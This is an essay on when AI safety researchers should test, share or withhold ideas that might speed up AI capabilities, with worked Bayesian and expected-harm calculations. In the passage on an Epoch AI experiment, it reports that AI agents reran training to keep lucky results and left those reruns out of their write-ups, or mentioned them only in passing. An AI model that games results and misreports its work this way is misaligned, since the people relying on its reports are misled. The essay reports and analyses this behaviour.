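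Language models also tend to agree with the person asking. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had made the model too flattering. Neither Bansal and colleagues nor Wen, Si and colleagues tested how forecasts change when someone presents an idea as her own. If a safety researcher writes that she is afraid her idea is dangerous, a model may agree because she said so. She can reduce the problem by describing the idea as somebody else's and asking whether it or a rival idea with the same goal would do better, then asking again with the order reversed.

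The strongest models belong to the companies she is afraid of helping, and her notes would pass through their computers. She could run a model with downloadable weights on hardware she controls, but in the tests by Bansal and colleagues, the two such models got the direction right only 69 and 72 percent of the time. A small specialized model may eventually do better. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* describes training 8-billion-parameter models, which are small enough to run on a good desktop computer, on 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 public leaderboards.

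Models can also help after an experiment has started. Engineers often train several versions of a model with different settings and stop early the ones that look worst. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) reports that the strongest models could rank some versions that still looked alike when told how they differed. In tests on the first stage of training language models, the researchers let OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol choose one version to continue after a fifth of the training budget had been used. Its choices were on average almost as good as the best version, and needed 34 to 43 percent less training than the usual method of keeping the current leaders. In later stages of training, its forecasts were no better than that method.

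### Too few people to ask

Millidge doubts that a group of trusted insiders can do this work, because requests would soon overwhelm them. If, to use made-up numbers, 500 safety researchers each had three worrying ideas a year and only ten practitioners were willing to listen, each practitioner would have to judge about three ideas a week on top of a full-time job. A reader of Conjecture's policy similarly warned that unless its coordinator treated quick answers as part of his duties, a team might wait months to share its work with people who would have sped it up.

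Millidge also thinks such a group would be too narrow. He points out that Einstein was a patent clerk when he did his early work, and could not have done it if a few elite professors had kept physics to themselves. This is a stronger objection to secret research than to private advice, since an adviser who says "that's old, go ahead and publish" helps make more research public. But it still applies if advisers usually say to wait.

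The people who know most about training large models are also the riskiest to ask, because they work at the companies that train them. If a researcher's idea is old, an engineer there could tell her so at once, and telling him would do no harm. But if it is new and good, he is among the people best placed to use it, and his employer may expect him to. Asking former employees, academics who train fairly large models, or the companies' own safety teams is a compromise. Former employees may still be bound by confidentiality agreements, and safety staff work near colleagues who could use the idea. Millidge would worry less than most people about telling other safety researchers, because he thinks one should generally trust them not to advance capabilities.

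Junior researchers are the most likely to overrate an idea, because they have seen the fewest fail, and they also don't know whom to ask. An established researcher can message a friend who trains models, while a student may know such people only through their famous papers. Telling a stranger about a supposedly dangerous idea is embarrassing, and the stranger may not answer.

People who work on preventing engineered pandemics face a more serious version of this problem because their secrets may concern weapons. One member of that community proposed an infohazard hotline, a trusted person whom newcomers could text at any time to ask whether something was an infohazard and where, if anywhere, they could discuss it. The proposal also included a written manual of what not to share and a closed, moderated online forum. Its author argued that newcomers needed this help because the experts they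 would normally learn from had almost no time for individual conversations. As a result, many juniors deferred to their seniors and kept to a short list of approved projects.

A hotline would suit capability ideas fairly well, because the answer would so often be that people tried the idea years ago. It would need someone who has trained large models, is willing to take the calls, and has no employer who would profit from them. The author noted that even senior biosecurity professionals draw the line in different places, so callers might still get different answers depending on who picked up.

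## Testing the idea

If a literature search and a conversation with an engineer don't turn up anyone who has tried the idea, the researcher can try it herself with a *small-scale test*, an experiment on a small model that takes little computation and is meant to show whether the idea deserves a larger trial. She would train a small language model twice on the same text, once in the usual way and once with its early layers replaced by the operation that needs less computation. Then she would compare how well the two models work and how much computation each needed.

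### What one pass is worth

The result won't be conclusive, because working ideas sometimes fail in a small model and useless ones sometimes pass. She can use Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out how much a result should change her estimate that the idea works. She needs the chance that the idea works before the test, the chance that a working idea passes, and the chance that a useless one passes. Suppose, for illustration, that these are 2 percent, 80 percent and 10 percent. The 2 percent fits the rough base rate for untested ideas from outside the large labs, but nobody seems to have measured the other two for tests like hers.

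Out of 1,000 such ideas, 20 work, and 16 of those pass. Of the 980 that don't work, 98 pass. So 114 ideas pass, and only 16 of them, or 14 percent, work. As a formula, the chance that an idea works, given that it passed, is

(0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.016 / 0.114 ≈ 0.14.

If she runs a second, independent test, she starts from 14 percent instead of 2 percent. About 13 of the 16 working ideas pass again, and so do about 10 of the 98 useless ones, so an idea that passes both tests has a 57 percent chance of working. The arithmetic is quicker with odds. She starts at 1 to 49, and each pass multiplies the odds by 8 (80 percent divided by 10 percent). Three passes would bring them to 512 to 49, or a 91 percent chance. An idea that fails the first test has less than a half percent chance of working.

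The second pass counts in full only if the two tests are independent. A useless idea that passed by luck will probably fail a rerun, but one that passed because she tuned the ordinary model badly will pass again. The optimizer Sophia might have kept passing its inventors' tests for this reason. If half of the 98 useless ideas that passed once pass again for a reason like this, an idea with two passes has a 21 percent chance of being real, instead of 57 percent. A good second test therefore changes whatever could have gone wrong in the first, such as the ordinary model's settings, its size or the code.

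A researcher also has to measure the right thing. The measure that takes the least computation is *loss*, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text. Zhao and colleagues tested a transformer with a different attention formula. Its loss was only 2.4 percent worse than the ordinary model's, but it scored 16 points lower on their tests of knowledge and reasoning. If a change like this saved computation, a researcher who looked only at loss might think she had found something important. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a gain of less than about half a point on those tests could come from chance differences between runs, so a single run of each version can't reveal a small effect.

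### What a pass changes

Most researchers can stop worrying after the first test. With these numbers, 886 of the 1,000 ideas fail it, and only 4 of those would have worked. A researcher whose idea fails can then talk about it freely and publish the interpretability finding that led to it.

Passing the test has the opposite effect. Two passes turn a guess of the kind engineers come up with every week into an idea that is more likely than not to work, and she now has the code and a graph to show it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth, like Leo Gao, has argued that people who build AI systems mostly ignore ideas until there is evidence that they work in practice. He thinks they are right to, since even useful ideas take months of work. In his view, a "flashy demo" gets their attention. Her results may not be flashy, but they are a step toward evidence that would make strangers take the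 idea seriously.

One reader asked Wentworth whether to run a big demonstration of a hypothetical technique for making neural networks recognize unfamiliar inputs, to learn whether it scaled, and then tell no one. The plan is coherent but hard to carry out. Keeping quiet about the best result of one's career is much harder than keeping quiet about half a page of notes, and an experiment leaves more behind, such as code, logs and files on rented computers.

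Few people would be in this position. If 1,000 authors each tested an idea and stopped at the first failure, about 23 would have two passes, and 13 of them would have an idea that works. Most of those 13 ideas would be minor, like a half-percent saving. A pass is dangerous because, without testing, the 13 authors would still have had their ideas but could not have told them apart from the 980 that don't work.

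### Whether testing is capabilities work

In 2024, Lawrence Chan accepted that researchers should think twice before publishing some capability ideas, such as a better way of setting a network's starting values or a trick for using hardware more fully, once small or medium-sized experiments have shown that they work. But he doubted that safety researchers reach that point by accident. He thought a researcher who goes out of her way to test a capability idea should take it as an obvious sign that she is "basically doing capabilities", and should perhaps do the safety work she says she wants to do.

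He has a point about the effects of this habit. If 2 percent of ideas work, a researcher who tests fifty of them to reassure herself will on average have tested one that works. By then she will also have become good at training models and spotting promising changes, so she will effectively be a capability researcher. Testing also takes time from her safety work.

Beren Millidge had in effect answered this objection a year earlier. He observed that people in the alignment community often look down on the capability work needed to test a supposedly dangerous idea. If everyone followed Chan's advice and still treated untested ideas as dangerous, no one would check whether they really were.

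The two are advising different people, though. Chan's advice suits a researcher who can put the idea aside, treat it as the long shot it probably is and go back to interpretability, but not one who is about to hold back a useful safety paper because of the idea or tell colleagues that she knows something dangerous. The second researcher would be acting on a claim about the world and asking others to bear some of the consequences, so it seems fair to expect some evidence. A test is worth running if the result would change what she does. If she would drop the idea either way, Chan is right that she should skip the test.

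Testing an idea can turn into developing it. When the first version fails, a researcher will be tempted to adjust it until it passes, and by then she is doing capability research. If she tests the idea as she wrote it down and stops at the first failure, she does very little capability research, but she will also dismiss some ideas that a small change would have fixed.

### From small models to large ones

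*Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an idea that needed such a repair. The idea concerns one of Chan's examples, the random values that a network's parameters have before training. The paper reports that making these values smaller cut the loss by about 0.05 in a model with 100 million parameters, but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. The researchers found that two other parts of the network were hiding the benefit in larger models, and when they removed these obstacles, the gain came back. Without that repair, someone who tested both sizes would reasonably have concluded that the benefit was disappearing.

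Small-model experiments seem to predict the direction of an effect more reliably than its size. Most of the changes that looked promising to Zhao and colleagues at 1.2 billion parameters also helped at 3 billion, and two that seriously damaged the smaller model did about as much damage to the larger one. They conclude that researchers can use the smaller model to filter out changes that don't help, but not to tell which of the others will help most. That is encouraging for a researcher with a small budget, but the evidence comes from about ten changes and a model only two and a half times as large.

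Small tests can also miss a real gain. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on 64 models trained from scratch, with between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters. One change it studied was adding Canon layers, which let neighboring words share information. The benefit was nearly invisible in a model of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion *tokens*, or word pieces, which is the kind of experiment a university can afford. At 8 billion parameters and ten or more times as much text, Canon layers reduced the training text needed by about 30 percent. The researchers also trained models on artificial tasks designed to isolate one skill at a time, and found differences that ordinary training missed, at a hundredth to a thousandth of the cost per run.

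The ideas that matter most may be the hardest to recognize in a small model. An earlier study estimated that better methods made language models 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retested well-known improvements in small models and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Most of the improvements saved less than half the computation, and their benefits overlapped, so the combined gain was little more than a third of what multiplying the separate gains would predict.

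The transformer itself was different, because its advantage grew with the amount of computation. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest standard of prediction and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. The researchers estimate that the ratio was about 77 at the scale of 2017's models. They also estimate that 88 percent of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from the switch to transformers and a later correction to the balance between model size and training text. The gain from that correction also grew with computation. These estimates rely on a long extrapolation, since none of their own models had more than 29 million parameters.

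If they are right, the 80 percent in the worked example is too high for the rare ideas that would worry a safety researcher most. Suppose only 40 percent of working ideas of this kind pass a small test. A failed test then lowers the chance that such an idea works from 2 percent to only about 1.3 percent, which is much less reassuring than the result in the worked example.

But Gundlach and colleagues could already see the transformer's growing advantage in tiny models, because they looked at how the gap changed with scale. The researcher can do the same by testing her idea at 8, 16 and 32 layers. If she can never replace more than three layers, the relative saving halves each time the number of layers doubles, and the idea matters less as models grow. If she can always replace the same share of the layers without making the model worse, she has a much better reason to worry. She learns more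 from the trend across sizes than from another run at the smallest size.

### What AI agents have changed

AI agents can now do much of the slow, fiddly work that, in Millidge's view, kept people from testing their ideas. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes how the research nonprofit METR tracks this ability with a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling about every 3.6 months. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

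*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the earlier analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that the people in its comparison are like new hires who don't know the project, and that the tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Swapping a few layers in a small model, training both versions and comparing them is that kind of task, and it might take a competent engineer a day or two, so an agent would have a fair chance of completing it.

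Agents can also find improvements on their own. The company Prime Intellect had 18 AI models work unsupervised on a version of the contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The models could change only the optimizer. According to Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, closed 82 percent of the gap between the starting point and the human record in about nine days. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 closed 8 percent.

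People working with agents have become faster too. In METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that adapts a trained model to a new purpose. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using an older model, Opus 4.6, achieved in eight.

Many researchers can afford the computing. Zhao and colleagues trained each model of 1.2 billion parameters on eight AI chips in about 16 hours. Assuming a chip rents for $2 an hour, one run costs about $250, and three runs of each version cost about $1,500. A much smaller model would be enough to reject most ideas.

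An agent's verdict is less reliable than a careful person's, though. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training method. The target was the gain that human researchers had reported for a method neither model had seen. Sol's best result was 15 percent of that gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both agents reran nearly identical training and kept the lucky results. Fable 5 noted that some reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left out its own reruns.

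Suppose an agent runs the researcher's test five times and reports only the best result. If useless ideas pass only by luck, 41 percent of them will pass, along with nearly all the working ones. By Bayes' rule, a pass then raises the chance that the idea works from 2 percent to about 5 percent, compared with 14 percent if the agent had run the test once. The researcher can guard against this by fixing the number of runs beforehand and reading the log of every one.

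An agent's failure can also mislead her. A newer model, Fable 5.1, had probably learned about the human method during training. Owen and Bye report that it tried to build the method, got several negative results and gave up, although the published method worked. If an agent reports that the researcher's layers made the model worse, it may have built them badly. She can check its skill by first asking it to reproduce a published change known to help.

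### The same test in other hands

Anyone who hears the idea can use the same agents to test it. Someone who would never spend three months on a suggestion from a forum comment might have an agent try it overnight, so obscurity protects a working idea less than it did when Wentworth wrote.

Someone still has to choose her suggestion from among thousands, and models are weaker at that. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, the staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Training models to choose research directions is hard because it can take a long time to learn whether a choice was good. If testing becomes easy enough, however, agents can try every suggestion instead of relying on someone to choose well.

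The largest AI companies have probably already tried many of the simple changes to a transformer that an outsider would think of. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a METR investigation which found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because AI was doing some of the research. The article quotes an estimate that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does. These companies also guard their results. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

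Large training runs are still expensive even when agents are cheap. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that AI research has sped up about twofold without running short of computing power, but that a shortage could arise if much of the progress depends on methods that help only at larger scales. If so, an outsider with an agent can test routine ideas, but only the companies with the most hardware can test ideas that need large scale. Publishing such an idea would mainly help those companies.

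If an idea can be tested on a small model, a researcher now has a reason to test it privately before posting it. When testing took months, she could post an untested idea and expect few people to try it. Now a reader could test it by the next morning, and if it worked, she might find out at the same time as everyone else. Testing it first lets her find out while she can still decide who else should know.

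## Rules for deciding whether to hold an idea back

A researcher often has to decide what to say about an idea before she has tested whether it works, and she also has three other questions to answer. People who have faced this decision have proposed several rules of thumb. Each rests on a guess about at least one of the four questions, and putting the questions in a single formula makes the guesses easier to see.

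### A formula for expected harm

The expected harm of sharing a capability idea is

chance that it works × chance that it is new × chance that sharing it makes someone act × size of the effect.

The size of the effect is how much sooner someone would build dangerous AI systems if the idea worked, was new and people acted on it. Suppose this is 30 days for the researcher's idea for making early layers use less compute. She is still excited, so she might give the idea a 50% chance of working, feel almost sure that it is new and think there is about a 50% chance that someone will act on it. A skeptic who knows how rarely untested ideas work would choose much lower numbers.

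| | Author's guess | Skeptic's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it works | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Chance that it is new | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Chance that someone acts | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Size of the effect | 30 days | 30 days |
| Expected harm | 6.75 days | 0.012 days, or about 17 minutes |

These numbers are only illustrations. The author and the skeptic agree about the size of the effect, but their probabilities differ by factors of 25, 4.5 and 5, which multiply to make the author's estimate more than 560 times the skeptic's.

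The formula leaves out the benefits of sharing. One way to compare them with the harm is to count both in days of safety work. Suppose that 1,000 people work on AI safety. If dangerous systems arrive one day sooner, the field loses 1,000 person-days of work. The author should share her idea only if doing so would save her and her colleagues more work than the field would lose. On her own guesses, the field would lose 6,750 person-days, or more than 18 years of one person's work. On the skeptic's guesses, it would lose 12. This comparison ignores other uses of the extra time, such as passing laws, and treats everyone's work as equally useful.

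The chances in the formula also depend on each other. Out of 1,000 ideas, the skeptic expects 20 to work and 200 to be new. If working ideas were as likely to be new as any others, 4 ideas would be both. But AI companies look for ideas that work and adopt them, so perhaps only 1 of the 20 is new. People who try a working idea will also see a gain and carry on, so the chance that someone acts on it might be 40 percent instead of 10 percent. These two corrections cancel out in this example, but nobody knows how large they are in practice. The safest method is to estimate how likely the idea is to be new if it works, and then how likely anyone is to act on it if it works and is new.

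A single chance close to zero is enough reason not to hold the idea back, so the researcher should start with whatever she can check easily. If the idea passes a test, both the chance that it works and the chance that someone acts on it go up. The effect is smaller if others would soon have found the idea anyway.

### Assuming that the idea does not work

The simplest rule is to assume that a capability idea doesn't work until someone shows that it does. This is good advice for ordinary ideas. Leo Gao writes in *leogao's shortform* that most plausible-sounding techniques don't work, and that most look good only next to a weak baseline. Millidge describes the ideas people call infohazardous as mostly "big, if true", and objects that people treat them as true from the start.

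The rule is right about 98 percent of the time if 2 percent of ideas work, but its rare mistakes can still matter a lot if a few ideas account for most of the harm. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 ideas work, that 19 of them would each bring dangerous AI one day closer, and that the last would bring it 1,000 days closer. Together they would bring it 1,019 days closer, and the last idea would account for 98 percent of that. If the last idea brought it only 30 days closer, the total would be 49 days. The rule would be wrong equally often in both cases, but its mistakes would do about 20 times as much harm in the first.

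A researcher's guess about whether her idea will work is unreliable, so she can also ask what would happen if it worked as well as she hopes. For example, her idea might make a model cheaper by replacing some of its layers. If she could only ever replace three layers, a large model would hardly get cheaper, and she can assume the idea doesn't work, since being wrong would matter little. If she could replace three eighths of the layers in a model of any size, even a 2 percent chance of success would justify a literature search and a conversation with an engineer before she posted anything. Her guess about the size of the savings is unreliable too, but setting an upper limit on them is easier than predicting whether the model will still work.

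Gao also writes that a good idea can take many tries before it works. That counts against the rule, because a researcher who drops her idea after one failure may be dropping a good one. But it also makes sharing the idea less dangerous, since someone who reads about it will probably give up after one failure too.

### Millidge's four conditions

Millidge's own rule is stricter. He calls an idea infohazardous only if there is strong evidence that it is a substantial advance, works at scale and is new to the field, and no reason to expect it to help safety more than capabilities. The rule doesn't cover whether anyone would act on the idea.

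A checklist can rank ideas differently from the formula. Suppose an untested idea is certainly new, has a 30 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of prompting someone to act, and would bring dangerous AI 1,000 days closer. Its expected harm is 90 days, but it fails Millidge's conditions because nobody has tested it. Suppose a second idea is also new, has been shown to work at scale, has a 50 percent chance of prompting someone to act, and would then bring dangerous AI one day closer. Its expected harm is half a day, yet it could meet all four conditions.

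Outsiders could also almost never meet these requirements, because showing that an idea works at scale takes hardware that few people outside the large companies have. A safety researcher with half a page of notes would never be entitled to call her idea dangerous. Millidge might accept this, since in his experience such people are nearly always wrong. He also allows for exceptions and asks readers to use common sense. Demanding evidence has a clear advantage over the formula, which depends on guesses. An author who overrates her idea will overrate it in the formula as well, and the answer will look more precise than it is.

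Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies how the brain might inform AI design, accepted that the conditions might have been an improvement in the circles Millidge knew, but objected to them as a general standard. He objected mainly to requiring that an idea work at scale. Byrnes expects the most powerful AI to come from a new approach that replaces today's methods. He compares current systems to airplanes and future ones to rockets not yet built. Inventing rocket fuel would be progress toward rockets, but it would not make any airplane faster. For this reason, Byrnes thought the most infohazardous AI work in the world was being done by obscure theoretical neuroscientists whose models did nothing impressive.

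If he is right, the most dangerous ideas would fail every test a researcher could run today. But his argument depends on a new approach being necessary. That seems less likely now than when he wrote in 2023, because AI systems have improved greatly since then and, as far as outsiders can tell, still use the transformer. The argument is also too easy to use, since anyone whose idea has failed can claim that it is one part of a larger approach. An author using this defense should at least be able to name the other parts and explain how they would fit together.

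Byrnes also thinks the starting point should be what exactly someone is about to say, to whom and in what setting, rather than whether an idea "is" infohazardous. He expects that somebody has already proposed the next big approach, whatever it turns out to be, and that few people noticed. A leading researcher or someone who controls research money could do harm by repeating it, but an unknown person hardly could.

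The chance that someone acts on an idea depends on how it is shared as well as on the idea itself. If that chance is 1 percent for a forum comment and 50 percent for a keynote with code, the keynote's expected harm is 50 times the comment's for the same idea. The researcher therefore has more choices than publishing or keeping silent. For example, she could describe what her model's early layers do, which is useful to other interpretability researchers, and leave out the suggestion that an operation that takes less compute could replace them.

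### Weighing safety against capabilities

Millidge's condition about safety raises the question of how to judge ideas that help both alignment and capabilities. Leake's answer was that a piece of work should help alignment more than it helps capabilities. A more lenient rule came up in a forum discussion of John Wentworth's views on secrecy: research is good if its ratio of alignment progress to capability progress is better than the average for all AI research. Almost any work with some alignment value would pass, because so much AI research contributes nothing to alignment.

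One participant worked out when this rule would be correct. Suppose somebody builds a very powerful AI once the world has made 100 units of capability progress, and the outcome is good only if the world has made enough alignment progress by then. Suppose also that other people produce 0.1 units of alignment progress for every unit of capability progress. Without the researcher's paper, the world will have 10 units of alignment progress when the AI arrives. If her paper adds 1 unit of capability progress and 0.2 units of alignment progress, other people produce only the remaining 99 units of capability progress, along with 9.9 units of alignment progress. The world then has 10.1 units of alignment progress, so the paper helps even though it advances capabilities five times as much as alignment.

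The rule of beating the average ratio of alignment to capability progress works only if progress adds up in interchangeable units, so that 0.2 units from an interpretability paper can stand in for 0.2 units of whatever alignment still lacks. Wentworth didn't accept the rule on its own, partly because a better ratio is not enough to survive if the total still falls short. The rule suits a researcher who knows roughly what other people will produce but not how much alignment progress the world needs. If she knew the required ratio but not what others would produce, her paper could change the outcome only if the others came close to that ratio, so she should compare her paper with the required ratio instead. If the world needed 30 units of alignment progress for every 100 of capability progress, a paper that added 0.2 units of alignment progress per unit of capability progress would fall short.

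### Relying on obscurity

Wentworth starts from the assumption that by default nobody cares. The median paper gets about zero citations apart from self-citations, and most people who cite a paper haven't read all of it. The median number of people who will make any effort to use an idea is zero. Under this model a researcher hardly needs to keep secrets, because she would have to work hard to get anyone to notice her idea. In the formula, the chance that someone acts is close to zero whatever the other numbers are.

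Wentworth relies on this model for most theoretical alignment work, provided the researcher does not publish impressive demonstrations, is not well known outside alignment, and is not working on something that would directly advance capabilities by a lot. If an idea would advance capabilities that much, he wants nobody to try it publicly, because even a few interested readers could include one who builds a demonstration. He would not publish such an idea and might tell no one. He would take precautions against government spies only for ideas that would give large gains immediately and that an adversary is likely to notice, because spies who stole a lesser idea would presumably not publish it.

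An author who relies on obscurity has to remain obscure, because people may go back and read her old posts if she becomes famous. Wentworth thinks this is seldom a serious problem, since most early work will turn out to have been unimportant for capabilities. He also expects most secrecy to last only until someone has tested the idea on a limited problem.

Byrnes replied that he was worried about a few pioneers who are working on the next big approach long before it arrives, not about the many ordinary engineers who follow whatever is fashionable. In his example, newspaper readers are following a race to build the fastest train, while one person who is trying to build the first rocket ignores the train news and studies the obscure literature on heat-resistant tiles, because he needs better ones. Such a pioneer doesn't need a demonstration, because he can recognize what he is looking for,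 and a warning in the text wouldn't put him off. Byrnes says that he takes useful insights from researchers whose views on AI safety he thinks are foolish, and that others can do the same with him.

Wentworth conceded most of this. So few people had done technical work on abstraction, his own subject, that anyone who searched for it could easily find his work. He also accepted that a pioneer could recognize a useful theory after studying it for a few days. It reassured him somewhat that anyone who found his posts would probably have come across a good deal about alignment too, but he didn't think this ruled out a careless pioneer. He concluded that obscurity protects an idea less from people who know what they want than from everyone else.

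Byrnes's ideal is to work out the whole path to very powerful AI, tell nobody, and then avoid publishing anything on that path. He admits that this is hard, especially the first step. A researcher who can't work out the path doesn't know which of her ideas are on it. But disagreement about the path hardly matters for an idea that makes a model's early layers use less computation. The idea would improve current models, and the people who build them already want such layers. The chance that they act on it depends on whether they notice it and find it plausible.

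Another alignment researcher called the obscurity model self-defeating, because alignment work that nobody cares about can't help the people who eventually build powerful AI or attract talented newcomers, many of whom want recognition. Wentworth answered that people who have thought hard about alignment know which questions to ask and will find obscure answers, while people who only want more powerful systems are less likely to look. Byrnes applies the same reasoning to pioneers, so Wentworth can't fully rely on obscurity to select the right readers.

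The obscurity model also assumes that readers have little time. One participant in the same discussion pointed out that this doesn't hold for AI systems, which can learn from everything a company includes in their training data. He thought that including alignment writing would usually do good because it could help AI systems with alignment research, though it could also help them understand how to deceive people. Another participant thought the question was too minor to worry about, since a system able to take over the world could come up with the ideas itself.

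### Whether silence costs nothing

A forum user who believed he had made slight progress on one kind of AI safety explained why he found it hard to share. If he was on the right track, almost anyone he told would use the work dangerously. If he was on the wrong track, which he thought far more likely, telling people would make no difference. Sharing could therefore only do harm. He gave the example of Nikola Tesla, who, as he tells it, died without revealing the details of a weapon that would shake buildings apart by resonance. Tesla's silence didn't matter, because the weapon would not have worked.

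Decision theorists would call silence the dominant choice here, because it is never worse than sharing and sometimes better. On this view, the researcher doesn't need to know how likely her idea is to work, because she should keep it to herself even if the chance is one in a million.

The argument fails because if she stays silent about a wrong idea, she misses the correction and a colleague may explore the same dead end. If the idea works, sharing it may also help safety research. She has to weigh these benefits against the expected harm. On the skeptic's guesses, with 1,000 safety researchers, the harm came to 12 days of one person's work, so a correction that spared her three weeks of brooding would outweigh it. On her own guesses, the harm came to 18 years, and nothing she could plausibly learn would outweigh that. She therefore has to estimate how likely the idea is to work.

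In *“Endgame safety” for AGI* (2023), Byrnes declines to discuss some of his views on how people will build human-level AI because they are "either wrong or infohazards". When a safety researcher objects that the answers would help with safety work, he suggests working on something else until a capability researcher publishes them, or preparing for each possible answer. He thinks waiting does little harm because he can point to long lists of other useful projects. If a company makes the discovery and keeps it secret, its own safety team can do the work that depends on it.

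This advice is reasonable for a researcher with other good projects, but poorly suited to one whose best project needs the missing answer. It also leaves Byrnes without feedback on views that he says may be wrong. He could share them in confidence, but he says in a footnote that secrets may be "a giant awful mess" that he would rather not burden others with.

Tan (2026) suspects that large companies have a store of internal alignment research that they can never publish, because it is too closely tied to commercially valuable methods for refining a model after its main training. He suggests that this may be why Anthropic's account of how it shapes the motivations of its Claude models was so sparse. He is guessing about what the unpublished research contains, and the companies' motives for withholding it are at least partly commercial. But if he is right, their silence leaves safety researchers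 elsewhere to do without results that already exist, or to spend time finding them again.

One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's views decided against strict secrecy for most work, although he thought there was a real chance that early alignment researchers would contribute to a disaster. He expected any solution to come from a group, and thought secrecy makes it much harder to collaborate, recruit good people and earn a living as a researcher. He made an exception for ideas with a clear path to a capability gain.

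Silence can also give information away. During the Second World War, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin to recommend an atomic bomb project, arguing partly that American, British and German scientists had suddenly stopped publishing on nuclear fission, until then a very popular subject. A well-known group that abruptly stops publishing on one subject might give a similar signal, though a single researcher who keeps one idea in her notes does not.

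People have also looked for ways to make it easier to share an idea with only some readers. One proposal on LessWrong would let trusted members see the title and summary of a sensitive post but require them to leave a visible record before reading the rest. The system would freeze the access of anyone who opened unusually many posts. Another reader pointed out that a leaker could pass on screenshots of the posts as he read them. The risk of such a leak may be acceptable for an idea with a 2 percent chance of working.

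### Adding momentum to ideas that people already know

Wentworth thinks that someone without a large following can usually discuss an idea that is already public. If the idea hasn't caught on yet, it probably won't spread easily, so one more mention changes little. In the formula, the chance that the idea is new is zero, so the harm is zero too.

A commenter in a forum discussion of OpenAI's o3 model disagreed. He assumed that somebody at each leading company had already thought of almost any idea an alignment researcher might have, so a lack of ideas was rarely the main obstacle. He thought it mattered more whether that person had a say in the company's research and believed in the idea enough to spend part of a limited budget on it. His example was o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. He thought it was very simple and that all its core ideas were in circulation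 in 2022, yet OpenAI seems to have needed about a year to build a prototype and two years to release it.

If that is how companies work, public discussion can make them more likely to try an idea even when the discussion contains nothing new. A research leader may come across a convincing argument for an idea he had dismissed, or he may keep thinking about it because everyone is talking about it until he finds a version he wants to try. He will also lose less face if the idea fails, because everybody was discussing it. The commenter concluded that people should avoid talking about possible capability insights, whether or not they are new.

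He is probably right that attention matters, and the formula should allow for it. It is better to ask how likely sharing is to add knowledge or attention than to ask only whether the idea is new. But the mechanism he describes depends on a great deal of discussion of the idea. One post by an unknown researcher doesn't get the whole industry discussing an idea, and it doesn't protect a research leader from blame if the idea fails. The advice fits a famous researcher, or a community that keeps returning to one subject, much better than it fits someone with half a page of notes. Cheaper tests have also weakened the point about budgets when an idea can be tried on a small model, but not when it needs a very large one.

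Strictly following the advice would also stop safety researchers from discussing published work. Millidge says he has already seen worries about infohazards discourage people from sharing publicly available papers, which leaves alignment researchers less informed about the state of the field. That would make them even worse at recognizing when their own ideas are not new.

### When several people have the same idea

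Suppose four people independently think of the same capability idea, and publishing it would do more harm than good. All four want what is best for the world, and each honestly estimates the effect of publishing. Three conclude that it would be harmful and say nothing. The fourth happens to underestimate the harm and publishes. The group's average judgment was right, but its most optimistic member decided for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

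In their model, each person's estimate is the true value of the action, V, plus a random error. When V is negative, the chance that one person wrongly thinks it is positive is 1 − F(−V), where F(x) is the chance that the error is smaller than x. If N people decide independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose the true value of acting is −1, people's errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each person acts if their estimate is positive. One person then acts wrongly about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50 percent with four people and 82 percent with ten, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased.

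The winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value, so sensible bidders bid less than their own estimate. Bostrom and colleagues apply the same reasoning to someone who is inclined to act. They recommend that she ask what the action is worth on the assumption that her estimate is the highest in the group. In their example, the true values average zero and vary as much as the errors in people's estimates. A person who decides alone should act whenever her estimate is above zero. With two people, each should act only if her estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

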